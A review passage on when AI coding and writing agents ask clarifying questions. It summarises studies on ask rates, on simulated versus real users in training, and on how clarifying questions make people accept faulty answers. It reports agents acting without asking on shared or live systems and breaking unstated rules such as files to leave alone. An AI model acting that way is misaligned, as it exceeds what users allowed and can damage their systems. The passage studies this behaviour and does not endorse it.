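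How often a model asks depends on the surrounding software too. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents vague instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting "the old" item when several fit that description. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software and 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex software makes it easier to ask. Across all combinations of model and software, the rate ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%.

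Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, since "which branch do you mean?" is easy to ask, but they did not reliably ask more when the intention was vague. They acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). According to the last row of the table of values, greater damage should make an agent ask even when it is fairly sure. Of the runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were correct and stayed within bounds when the target was clearest, compared with 8.6% when it was vaguest.

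*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek v4, in four agent programs. When instructions were unclear, the agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the programs and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth. Nobody replied. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result under complete instructions.

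| Missing information | Task finished | Rules followed | Both | Both, if someone had replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as the data source | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules, such as files to leave alone | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

If the tasks on which agents asked were typical, the gains imply that they asked in roughly a third of runs with a missing goal but only about 4% of runs with a missing rule. An agent without a goal gets stuck and asks, whereas one that hasn't been told about a rule can finish the task and break the rule without noticing. How much to blame the agent is debatable, since a person who was never told about the rule might not ask either.

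Asking more questions does not always help. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success levelled off as agents asked more questions, and that users could answer a smaller share of them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 real-world sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped work, 35% of the stops were due to a choice between approaches and 13% to a vague or incomplete request. These figures suggest that the agent responds to difficulty, but Anthropic warns that some of its questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

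### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these results depend on a language model that plays the user. It replies at once, never leaves, and usually has the missing detail in its instructions. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters for training assistants in general, not only for clarifying questions. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user, then had 283 people compare the assistants while working on pieces of writing.

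Training an assistant with a language model that played the user raised its score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With real people, the trained assistant beat the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%). Using a larger simulator produced a significantly better assistant only when the simulator was trained on real messages.

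Simulators may be more reliable for comparing finished assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulators with detailed user profiles had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings of assistants for maths tutoring and writing.

CollabLLM was trained with a role-playing simulator, but it also did well with real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model, and cut time by 15.6% compared with the model that was only prompted to ask questions. One participant complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions, and another complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. Suh and colleagues used similar writing tasks but a smaller model and a different reward, so the two trials don't directly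 contradict each other.

Satisfaction can be misleading. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Everyone then read answers the researchers had prepared, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one matched a wish to install the lock without help but set a two-week timeline when the deadline was one week.

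| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Faults that participants pointed out | 38% | 30% (not significant) |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They accepted more correct answers, which is partly reasonable because those answers matched their preferences, while the other group's matched only by luck. But their acceptance of faulty answers rose by almost as much, so they had become less critical without getting better at telling correct answers from faulty ones. The effect was strongest when the fault concerned something a question had covered. Participants accepted 60% of these answers and 43% of those with faults elsewhere.

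If 20 of every 100 answers contain such a fault, users would accept about eight of the faulty answers when the model asks no questions and ten when it does. Two extra unnoticed errors are a small harm if the model would otherwise guess the wrong reading 40% of the time, but they are one more reason to answer directly if it already has the right reading nine times out of ten. A reward based on user satisfaction would not account for these errors, since Zheng and colleagues found that satisfaction rose even though two thirds of the answers were faulty.
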